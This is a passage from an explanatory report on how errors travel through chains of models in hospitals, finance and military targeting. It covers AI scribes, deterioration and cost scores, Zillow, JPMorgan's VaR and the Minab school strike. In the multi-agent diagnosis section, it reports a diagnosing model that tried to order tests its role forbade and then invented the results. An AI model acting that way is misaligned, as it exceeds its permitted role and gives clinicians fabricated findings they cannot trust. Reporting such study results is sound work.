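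The simulation used only 20 mistakes, and the researchers chose them themselves. Even if the mistakes had been a random sample, 11 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The totals fall to 9 and 11 if false denials like the one about black stools don't count as carried errors. The researchers tested the scribes in August 2025, and vendors update such products often. The study shows that scribes can carry an interpreter's error into the record, but not how often they do so in clinics.

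### Whisper in the consulting room

AI scribes depend on a separate model to turn speech into text. A common choice is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper transcribes most speech very well, but it sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke, especially during pauses and background noise. OpenAI recommended against using Whisper for decisions where errors could have serious consequences.

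Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported that the company Nabla had built a medical scribe on Whisper, which it trained further on medical language. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the scribe, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. Nabla knew that Whisper could invent text and said it was working on the problem. It required clinicians to edit and approve each note.

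A warning about decisions can apply to a transcript even when the company that produces it makes no decisions, because doctors and insurers make decisions from notes and risk models use them as input. Nabla could fairly answer that its tool only wrote notes, and US regulation makes a similar distinction. Most scribes escape review by the Food and Drug Administration because vendors can classify them as administrative tools, according to Topaz and colleagues.

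Nabla also erased the original audio, for what it called data safety reasons. Companies have good reason not to keep recordings of medical visits, which are highly sensitive. But William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Without the recording, clinicians and later readers can check a transcript for errors or omissions only against the memory of the people who were there.

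The original warning can also weaken as the model moves between catalogs. Microsoft's April 2025 catalog page, *openai-whisper-large*, opens by advising "caution in high-risk domains". A developer who read only that could reasonably conclude that medical use is acceptable with care.

The best-known error rates for Whisper, now mainly of historical interest, come from *Careless Whisper*. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on more than 13,000 short clips from recordings used to study aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful. One transcript mentioned a nonexistent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

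Newer studies mostly use clips that contain no speech, so any text is an error. Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found that the same model produced text for 86.9% of their clips. They cut this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it processed the audio, which made it only slightly less accurate on real speech.

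Switching to another model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, tested four speech models other than Whisper on noise, and they produced text for 25% to 36% of the clips. The paper's own method reduced this to 4.5%. Whisper's faults can also spread to later models, because developers have trained some of them, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026).

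Koenecke and colleagues used recordings of people talking, while the later studies used recordings in which nobody spoke, so the rise from 1% in 2024 to 87% in 2026 does not mean that Whisper got worse. The difference between 40.3% and 86.9% also shows how much the rate depends on the choice of clips. A medical visit is mostly speech with some silence, and a product can remove the silence before the audio reaches the model. None of these studies measured medical visits, so the current rate of invented text in clinics is unknown.

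### A deterioration score used on a new disease

When COVID-19 filled hospitals in spring 2020, doctors needed to know which patients would get worse. Many hospitals already had a general score for this, the Epic Deterioration Index. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a greater risk of death or of needing a rapid-response team, resuscitation or intensive care in the next 12 to 38 hours.

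Epic developed its Deterioration Index on data from three healthcare organizations between 2012 and 2016, before COVID-19. Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) write in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* that hospitals were nevertheless using it widely for COVID-19 patients, in conflicting ways and with very different thresholds. No peer-reviewed study had shown that it was valid for any group of patients.

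Singh and colleagues tested the score on 392 COVID-19 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between March and May 2020. Clinicians could not see the scores, so the scores could not have affected treatment. In 103 cases (26%), the patient deteriorated, meaning they needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The score's AUC was 0.79. At a threshold of 68.8, it flagged 14% of patients, and 74% of those flagged deteriorated. But it flagged only 39% of the 103 who deteriorated.

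Hospitals were using the score outside the patient population for which its validity had been established. At Michigan, this did little harm to how well the score ranked patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the index, covering about 543,000 patients with and without COVID-19, and also reported an AUC of 0.79. Results for COVID-19 varied, however, with an AUC of 0.80 in another Michigan study and only 0.63 in a study of 500 patients by Mu and colleagues. A hospital that started using the score in March 2020 could not have known how well it would rank its COVID-19 patients.

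*Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that 20.6% of COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of general ward patients. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, this difference alone would make the odds that a flag was right about six times higher for COVID-19 patients. The new population made the flags much less reliable in the bed-planning example, but here it probably made them more reliable. Still, a hospital that kept its old threshold might have flagged far more patients than its intensive-care unit could take, even though most of the flags were right.

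Hospitals also wanted to use the score to find patients who could safely move to less intensive care, such as a field hospital. Singh and colleagues tested this on 286 patients who had spent 48 hours in the hospital without deteriorating or going home. The AUC for predicting deterioration over the rest of the stay was only 0.65. Among patients whose score had never exceeded 37.9, one in ten later deteriorated. This use also extended the prediction from the next day or so to the rest of the stay, and a patient at low risk over the shorter period may still deteriorate before discharge. Singh and colleagues advise against reducing anyone's care based on the score alone.

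Later tests on broader groups of patients have not settled how well the index works. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, studied more than 5 million predictions for 13,737 patients. The index did acceptably when they judged each prediction separately, but poorly when they judged each hospital stay as a whole. Tuttle and colleagues had found the opposite for Epic's sepsis model, which looked much better by stay than by hourly prediction. A hospital therefore can't assume that one way of counting always makes a model look better.

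Hospitals had some evidence for the index, since Epic had tested it at three sites, with an average AUC of 0.80 by Patel and colleagues' calculation. That figure was roughly right for ordinary patients, but hospitals mistakenly relied on it for a disease on which nobody had tested the index.

### A prediction of cost read as a measure of need

People can also misunderstand what a score measures, even when it is used for the right patients, with the right threshold and a doctor's review. US health systems run programs that give their sickest patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because these programs are expensive, health systems use commercial software to choose who gets a place. One widely used product predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and health systems treated a high score as a sign of great need.

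*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted cost well, in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

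The same scores measured health much less accurately. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

The gap arose because sick people generate costs only if they receive care. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination. A correct prediction of lower spending therefore gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient, so the Black patient had to be sicker to reach the cut-off.

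The researchers estimated the effect by simulating a program that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors' review corrected little of this. Software referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for the program. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic illnesses would have given 26.9%. The doctors saw information about each patient's history, but they were still working from a list based on the score.

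When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new version used the same data and kind of model, and changed only what it predicted.

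The validity condition that failed was the quantity predicted, which was cost rather than need. This case fits the definition of context stripping only loosely, because no undeclared consumer repurposed the score. The manufacturer itself chose cost as a stand-in for need, as most of the industry did, and sold the score for selecting patients. The choice was defensible, since one aim of these programs is to save money. But testing the score against actual costs could not have shown whether cost was a good stand-in for need, however many patients the test covered.

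### The best model for each step

The scores in the last two cases mostly went to people, but in a chain of diagnostic agents, each model's output goes to another model. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether choosing the best model for each step produces the best chain.

They used 2,400 real cases from one hospital. Every patient had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain, and had appendicitis (957 cases), an inflamed gallbladder (648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis (257). The researchers divided diagnosis into three roles:

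- gathering information, by ordering examinations, lab tests and scans
- interpreting lab results as high, normal or low
- diagnosing, by ranking the possible diseases

Bedi and colleagues set aside 20 cases for writing prompts, then used half of the rest to choose models and half for the final test. To choose the models, they had each of eight candidates do all three jobs alone. GPT-4o scored best at gathering, GPT-4.1 at interpreting (85.4% of lab values) and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosing (78.0% of cases). They combined these three models into a chain called Best of Breed.

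The Best of Breed chain gave the right diagnosis in 67.7% of the 1,190 test cases. The best alternative, with Gemini gathering and interpreting and GPT-4o diagnosing, reached 77.4%. Of the 25 other chains, 23 beat Best of Breed, as did seven of the eight models working alone.

The most worrying errors came from the diagnosing model, Gemini. In 165 cases (13.9%), it tried to order more tests, which its role didn't allow, and then made up the results. The top alternative did this in five cases. Best of Breed's gatherer also stopped before it had essential information in 7.1% of cases, compared with 1.9% for the alternative, and often failed to order scans for patients with pancreatitis.

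Bedi and colleagues blame poor information flow between models. Models from different developers format and phrase things differently, they argue, so details get lost at the handoffs, and the diagnosing model adapted poorly to output from unfamiliar models. They also point to their score for information gathering, which was the share of recommended test types that a model ordered, divided by the total number of tests it ordered. This score rewarded ordering fewer tests but didn't measure whether the diagnosing model would have the information it needed.

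Their detailed results suggest that the gatherer matters more than the mix of developers:

| Gathers | Interprets | Diagnoses | Correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.7% |

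A chain of three GPT-4o copies did badly, even though their shared style should have made each copy's output easy for the next to interpret. It did better when Gemini replaced GPT-4o as the information gatherer. In the Best of Breed chain, replacing only the gatherer with Claude or Llama raised accuracy by about five points. All seven chains in which GPT-4o gathered information scored between 67% and 72%.

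GPT-4o had qualified for the role by covering 64% of the recommended kinds of test, above the researchers' minimum of 50%. In the chain, it covered 46%, below that minimum. It covered 52% when it worked alone on the test cases, so the chain accounts for only part of the drop from 64%. The handoffs probably also did some harm, since GPT-4o was right 74.0% of the time alone and less often when three copies of it worked in a chain.

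Gemini's 78% in the selection test had also depended on being able to order its own tests, including another scan whenever the diagnosis was uncertain. In the chain, it had to diagnose from whatever tests GPT-4o had ordered. It still tried to order tests, which suggests that it was missing information it would normally have collected.

The result comes from one hospital and four diseases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's models might do much better. The chain was also simple, and the diagnosing model couldn't send a case back for more tests, which a real system could easily allow. The ten-point gap is probably somewhat too large, because the researchers picked the top alternative by its score on the same test cases. But Best of Breed also scored below almost every other system, so a lucky choice of alternative can't explain its poor result.

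### From a wrong note to a harmed patient

Researchers have documented AI errors in drafts, scores and diagnoses, but they still lack evidence of how such an error moves through the medical record and affects a patient.

Sorin and Klang call for studies that trace errors from the visit through the AI draft and signed note to every later referral, order, registry entry and AI summary. Such studies would record whether anyone corrected each error and whether it affected care. Togunwa and Platt found few studies of how AI-written notes affect the risk models and statistics that use them.

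This kind of error can cause harm, as it did with older dictation software. Topaz and colleagues describe a report that read "no vascular flow" where the doctor had said "normal vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. In another case, a transcription error about a tumor's location led to surgery on the wrong site.

Finding out how often AI scribes cause such harm would take a very large study. Suppose that 2% of notes contain a serious error, that one in ten of those errors affects a decision, and that one in 50 of those decisions harms the patient. At these invented rates, one patient would be harmed for every 25,000 notes. A pilot study of a few hundred visits would almost certainly find no harmed patients, while a health system with 2.5 million AI-written notes would have about 100.

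The researchers would also need the original recordings, at least for a sample of visits, because they can't tell from the notes alone what a scribe left out. They would also need records from every organization that received the notes. The surgeon who operates on the breathless patient may work for a different hospital, which has no reason to connect a complication during surgery with a sentence missing from a note about a knee.

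## Financial chains: ratings, risk figures and price estimates

In finance, as in hospitals, one group's estimate often becomes another's input. Banks use rating agencies' estimates of default risk to build new products, and a risk figure from one department determines how much another may trade. The first two cases, mortgage securities and a JPMorgan risk model, involve statistical models from before modern AI. The third, Zillow's home-price estimate, uses machine learning.

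### Securities built from other securities

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and it defaults if the borrower fails to pay. Agencies such as Moody's and Fitch rate bonds on a scale that starts at AAA, the safest, and ratings of BBB or better count as investment grade. Until fairly recently the agencies mostly rated single borrowers, which didn't require knowing whether several borrowers would default at the same time.

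Structured finance made that question essential. A bank pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool, called tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, start with a pool of two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the junior tranche has a 19% chance of failing and the senior tranche has a 1% chance, which makes the senior tranche much safer than either bond.

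The 1% depends heavily on the estimates behind it. Suppose each bond's true chance of default is 15% instead of 10%, or 1.5 times the estimate. The senior tranche's chance of failing is then 0.15², or 2.25%, which is 2.25 times the original figure. If a bank pools two such senior tranches from separate pools and divides them again, the new senior tranche's chance of failing is about 0.05% instead of 0.01%, or about five times the estimate.

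A wrong correlation does similar damage. If each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation between defaults is ρ, both default with probability

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

At p = 10%, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.2 raises the chance that both bonds default, and so that the senior tranche fails, from 1% to 2.8%, although neither bond has become riskier. With perfect correlation the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, so it is no safer than the bonds.

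Coval and colleagues then simulated securities closer to the real products. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds each. They assumed that each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years and that investors would recover half their money after a default. Defaults had a correlation of 0.20 within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle tranche absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. This first layer is a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). For the second layer, they pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool in the same way.

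The bonds themselves would have rated just below investment grade. The table gives the tranches' ratings, without plus and minus signs, under the original estimates and after a change to one of them:

| Tranche | Original estimates | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First layer, senior | AAA | AAA | A | A | BBB |
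| First layer, middle | BBB | B | CCC | BB | B |
| Second layer, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Second layer, middle | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | B | C |

A rise in default probability from 5% to 7.5% would leave the bonds in the BB range but lower the second layer's middle tranche from AAA to BBB. Doubling the default probability to 10% causes losses that grow with each layer. The bonds' expected payoff falls from 97.5 to 95 cents on the dollar, a loss of about 2.6%, while the first layer's middle tranche loses 8% of its expected payoff and the second layer's loses 50%.

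The agencies had developed default estimates to grade individual bonds. Issuers and the agencies then reused such estimates to design and rate tranches, and later tranches of tranches, but lost track of how much error each use could tolerate. An estimate can be accurate enough to put a bond in the right category and still be far too rough for a tranche built from other tranches.

The loans had changed too. Many of the real pools contained subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Large-scale subprime lending was new, so there was little history for estimating defaults, and the borrowers' average credit quality was falling. Lenders had also made many of the loans in the same regions and years, which made simultaneous defaults more likely.

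By 2006, according to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite, 55% of CDOs by value had other structured products as collateral, up from 2.6% in 1998. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans. Of 30 AAA tranches in such products that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 ended up with junk ratings.

The simulation does not estimate how much of this collapse came from amplified errors, because its parameters do not match any particular market. Agencies also had a financial reason to give generous ratings, since structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006. Layering doesn't make every security fragile. When the default probability doubled, the first layer's senior tranche lost only 0.01% of its expected payoff, because the two tranches beneath it absorbed almost all the losses.

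Investors also misread what a rating measures. It reflects how likely a security is to default, or how much its holders can expect to lose, but not when the losses will come. A company's bond may fail in a good year because of bad management, while a senior tranche of a large, varied pool fails mainly when many borrowers default together, usually in a recession. The two can have the same rating, but the tranche's losses arrive when the investor's other holdings are also falling. Coval and colleagues argue that using the same scale for both made them look comparable when they were not.

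### JPMorgan's spreadsheets

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. JPMorgan's daily figure used a 95% level, so a VaR of $100 million meant the bank expected to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. Banks limit how much risk a desk may take by capping its VaR.

In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, was over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. It held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. A mathematician had built a new model to measure the portfolio's risk. According to The Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013), which draws on the bank's internal investigation, the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data between them by hand.

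JPMorgan's model reviewers knew about the manual work. They approved the model in January on the understanding that the office would automate that work, but the office started using the figures for its risk limits before doing so. A US Senate subcommittee later reported that the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million when the new model took effect, which put it back under the limit. Risk managers who compared $66 million with the limit had no sign that the model's approval was conditional. JPMorgan also gave the lower figures to investors in April, then returned to the old model in May and roughly doubled the average VaR it had reported for the first quarter.

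The bank's investigators found that one calculation divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeler had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result would be 10 / 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 / 210, or 4.8%. The sum is always twice the average, so every change looked half as large as it was. VaR depends on how much prices and rates have moved in the past, so understating those movements generally lowers it.

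The investigators could not establish how much this error contributed to the halving of the VaR. They did not know whether it affected every instrument, and the new model also differed from the old one by design. Automation might not have removed the error, since a program can repeat a wrong formula, but replacing the spreadsheets would have given someone a reason to examine each formula again.

The portfolio lost more than $6 billion in 2012. The trades caused the losses, and the low VaR removed one of many warnings about them. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of the year, and the trading continued. Managers who tolerated those breaches might well have tolerated a high VaR too. The case is strong evidence that a number can be used without the conditions under which it was approved, but weaker evidence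 that keeping those conditions attached would have prevented the losses.

### Zillow's estimate as a cash offer

The real estate website Zillow has published the Zestimate, an estimate of a home's value, since 2006. Homeowners and buyers used it as a free guide. In February 2021 Zillow began using it as an opening cash offer in Zillow Offers, its business of buying homes, making light repairs and reselling them. Claims Journal (2021) reported that more than 500,000 homes qualified and that an inspector visited each home before Zillow paid for it.

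In the announcement, Zillow (2021) reported a median error of 1.9% for the Zestimate, but only for homes on the market. The Zestimate uses listing data, so it can draw on recent information about these homes that it may lack for others. The announcement gave no error rate for homes off the market, although Zillow Offers mainly appealed to owners who wanted to avoid listing their homes.

The offers also required a different kind of estimate. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022) described the Zestimate as an estimate of a home's current value, but a company that repairs and resells the home needs to know what it will sell for later. Even with a perfect estimate of today's value, the company would lose money if prices fell, or rose too slowly to cover its costs, before the resale.

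Turning the estimate into an offer can also make its errors more expensive. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000, and the estimate is 2% too high for half of them and 2% too low for the rest. If a website only displays the estimates, the errors average out to zero. If Zillow offers to buy at those prices, owners offered $408,000 are more likely to accept than those offered $392,000. In the extreme case, only the owners with the higher offers accept, and Zillow overpays by $8,000 on every home it buys. Its inspectors could correct mistakes about a home's condition, but they couldn't stop owners from turning down low offers.

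Zillow closed the business in November 2021. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In its quarterly results, Zillow (2021) reduced the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter.

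A rough calculation suggests that the estimate's advertised error would explain less than a quarter of the loss. Spread over the 9,680 homes bought in the quarter, $304 million is about $31,000 per home, or around 8% of the average revenue of $387,000 per home sold. Overpaying by 1.9% on every home would account for only about $7,300 of that. The actual errors could have been larger, because 1.9% is a median and applies to homes on the market, but they would have had to be much larger than advertised to explain the whole loss.

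Investors suing Zillow blame its pricing strategy. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, recounts their claims. Zillow Offers originally based its prices on an algorithm and the work of pricing analysts. When purchases fell behind target, the investors say, a program called Project Ketchup let managers raise the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. On a $387,000 home, 7% is about $27,000, most of the average shortfall. But 7% is the highest increase alleged, and the average may have been much smaller.

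The investors' complaint, which the law firm Kessler Topaz published, also alleges that managers thought the model was pricing homes too low for the market at the time. If that is true, people overrode the algorithm because its offers were too low to win enough homes. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* likewise describes the allegation that Zillow offered considerably more than the Zestimate.

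Zillow said that home prices had proved much harder to forecast than it expected. It also said it couldn't renovate and resell homes quickly enough, which delayed sales and left it exposed to price changes for longer. Zillow's account is compatible with the investors', since a company can deliberately overpay and also misjudge the market. No court has yet tested the investors' account. A judge has set the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. Real Estate News (2026) reported in August that Zillow had asked the US Supreme Court to overturn a ruling in the class action.

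The Zestimate alone is therefore a poor explanation for the losses. Zillow's results do not separate the homes it bought after a Zestimate offer from the rest, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the losses came from the estimate. The reuse still mattered, because an error that costs Zillow almost nothing in a free guide can cost it thousands of dollars in an offer.

### How bank supervisors treat reused models

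Zillow Offers was not a bank, but US bank supervisors have published guidance on this kind of reuse since 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2.

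The agencies recognize that a sound model with accurate outputs can still be risky if someone misuses it. When a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, they advise it to consider analyzing the new use and its limits further, and to review its existing controls. In the hospital example, this would have meant checking how the sepsis flags perform on routine patients before giving them to the bed-planning program. The advice works only if someone notices that the use has changed, so it helps little with undeclared consumers.

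The guidance also covers the problem in the CDO case, where many products depended on the same kind of estimate. The agencies recommend assessing model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. Aggregate risk includes the ways models interact and depend on one another, and any assumptions, data or methods they share. A bank's model inventory should contain enough information to understand both kinds of risk. But the agencies do not specify how to calculate aggregate risk, or require a map of which models use other models' outputs.

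When a bank needs to use a model before validation is finished, the agencies advise it to tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations, and to consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. JPMorgan would have benefited from following that advice, but guidance alone may not have been enough, since the 2011 text was already in force when the bank approved its spreadsheet model.

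*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, describes the new guidance as shorter and less demanding than the old. The new guidance no longer explains in detail how to compare VaR forecasts with later losses or how to verify computer code, both of which bear on JPMorgan's failure. The agencies consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold of $1 billion. They say they will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

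The definition of a model is also narrower, and excludes simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would probably still qualify, because it applied statistical theory. A separate spreadsheet that only added up or converted the model's results might not, even though an error in it could distort the same risk limit. Orrick expects that banks may be able to remove some spreadsheet calculations and rule-based tools from the inventories they built under the old definition.

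The Bank of England's counterpart, supervisory statement SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their required capital with their own models. It is firmer than the US guidance on two points that matter for chains. Independent validation is one of its five principles, whereas the US agencies now write that a validation's quality depends more on its rigor than on how a bank organizes it. The Bank of England also expects a model inventory to help identify how models depend on one another, which is more specific than the US request for sufficient information.

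The largest gap in the US guidance is generative and agentic AI, which the agencies left out of scope because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to choose suitable controls for them through their general risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

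This exclusion can leave part of a chain outside the guidance. Suppose a language model, which the guidance excludes, reads loan applicants' bank statements and fills in their monthly income for a conventional credit-scoring model, which the guidance covers. The bank validated the scoring model on incomes that staff had checked against payslips. If the language model counts transfers between an applicant's own accounts as earnings, it will overstate some applicants' incomes, and they will get better credit scores than they should.

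A careful bank could still catch this error under the guidance, because the agencies treat the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. A proper check of the scoring model would include checking where the incomes come from. But the guidance would not apply if language models made the whole decision, because the chain would contain no conventional model. Bajaj and colleagues tested such a system on invented credit applications and found that the approval rate changed with the order in which four agents took turns.

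## Military chains: from stored intelligence to a strike

Armed forces also pass judgments along a chain. One person collects information about a site, another decides what the site is, and others later act on that decision, often without seeing the evidence.

Suppose a satellite photographs a walled naval base in 2014 because analysts want to count its patrol boats. One analyst notes that a building near the wall is probably a barracks, and a colleague enters the building in a database of potential targets. In 2026, planners looking for naval targets find the entry and put the building on a proposed strike list. Lawyers review the list, a commander approves it, and a ship's crew fires a missile at the coordinates.

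By then, the crew has only a location and a time. The evidence that the building is a barracks has gone through four handoffs, and each one should have carried a caveat along with the result:

| Step | Result | Caveat that should go with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor or database record | Images of a site | When and why someone collected them |
| Classification | A label, such as "barracks" | How sure the analyst was, and which building the label covers |
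| Nomination | A place on a proposed strike list | The date of the newest evidence, and who or what proposed the target |
| Review | An approval | What the reviewers checked, and how long the approval lasts |
| Strike | Coordinates and a time | Any remaining condition, such as confirming that the site is still in military use |

A record can have several dates, so the age of its evidence is easy to lose. An entry copied into a new list last week looks recent even if it is based on a 12-year-old photograph. The purpose of collection also matters, because images good enough for counting boats may not show who enters or leaves a building.

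Age alone can make many records wrong. If 2% of listed buildings changed use each year (an invented rate), about 20 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong after one year and 183 after ten.

The US targeting process has several checks that should catch an old record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Staff nominate targets, legal advisers review them, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them. The New York Times (2026) reported that intelligence officers should use newer imagery or other data to verify a target when DIA data is old. Target vetting also checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes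 it as optional.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media have given death tolls from 168 to 182.

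The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), from the advocacy site YAC News, reports that the mission also found that two missiles struck the school a short time apart, and that the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile. If the mission is right, the missiles worked as intended, and the error was in the choice of target.

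The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Its building had once been part of that base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the school and the base at some point from 2013 to 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The school also had a website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

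People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the DIA's coding still labeled the building a military target when the data reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates.

At least one analyst had noticed the change. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, describes a 2019 note in a software tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

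Commanders also had a more general warning. The military's software for developing targets included alerts about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. Three sources told CNN that senior officials received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026). Cohen reported for CNN that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

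The site also went through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and surveillance data and helps staff plan strikes. In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day, EconoTimes reports, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

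The accounts differ on what the US thought it was hitting. One person told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the UN mission found that the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not verified it sufficiently. These accounts may be compatible, since an old label could have put the building on the target list and a report about the commander could have made the strike more urgent. But if the intelligence about the commander was new, correcting the old record might not have prevented the strike.

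The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In its view, the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that the report is not legally binding and that the White House and State Department rejected it. The US has not officially accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

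### The dispute over AI's role

Early reporting mostly blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They thought the compound had probably been on a list the US had built over decades, and that analysts had missed new walls and public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because it can compare far more images and documents than people can. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

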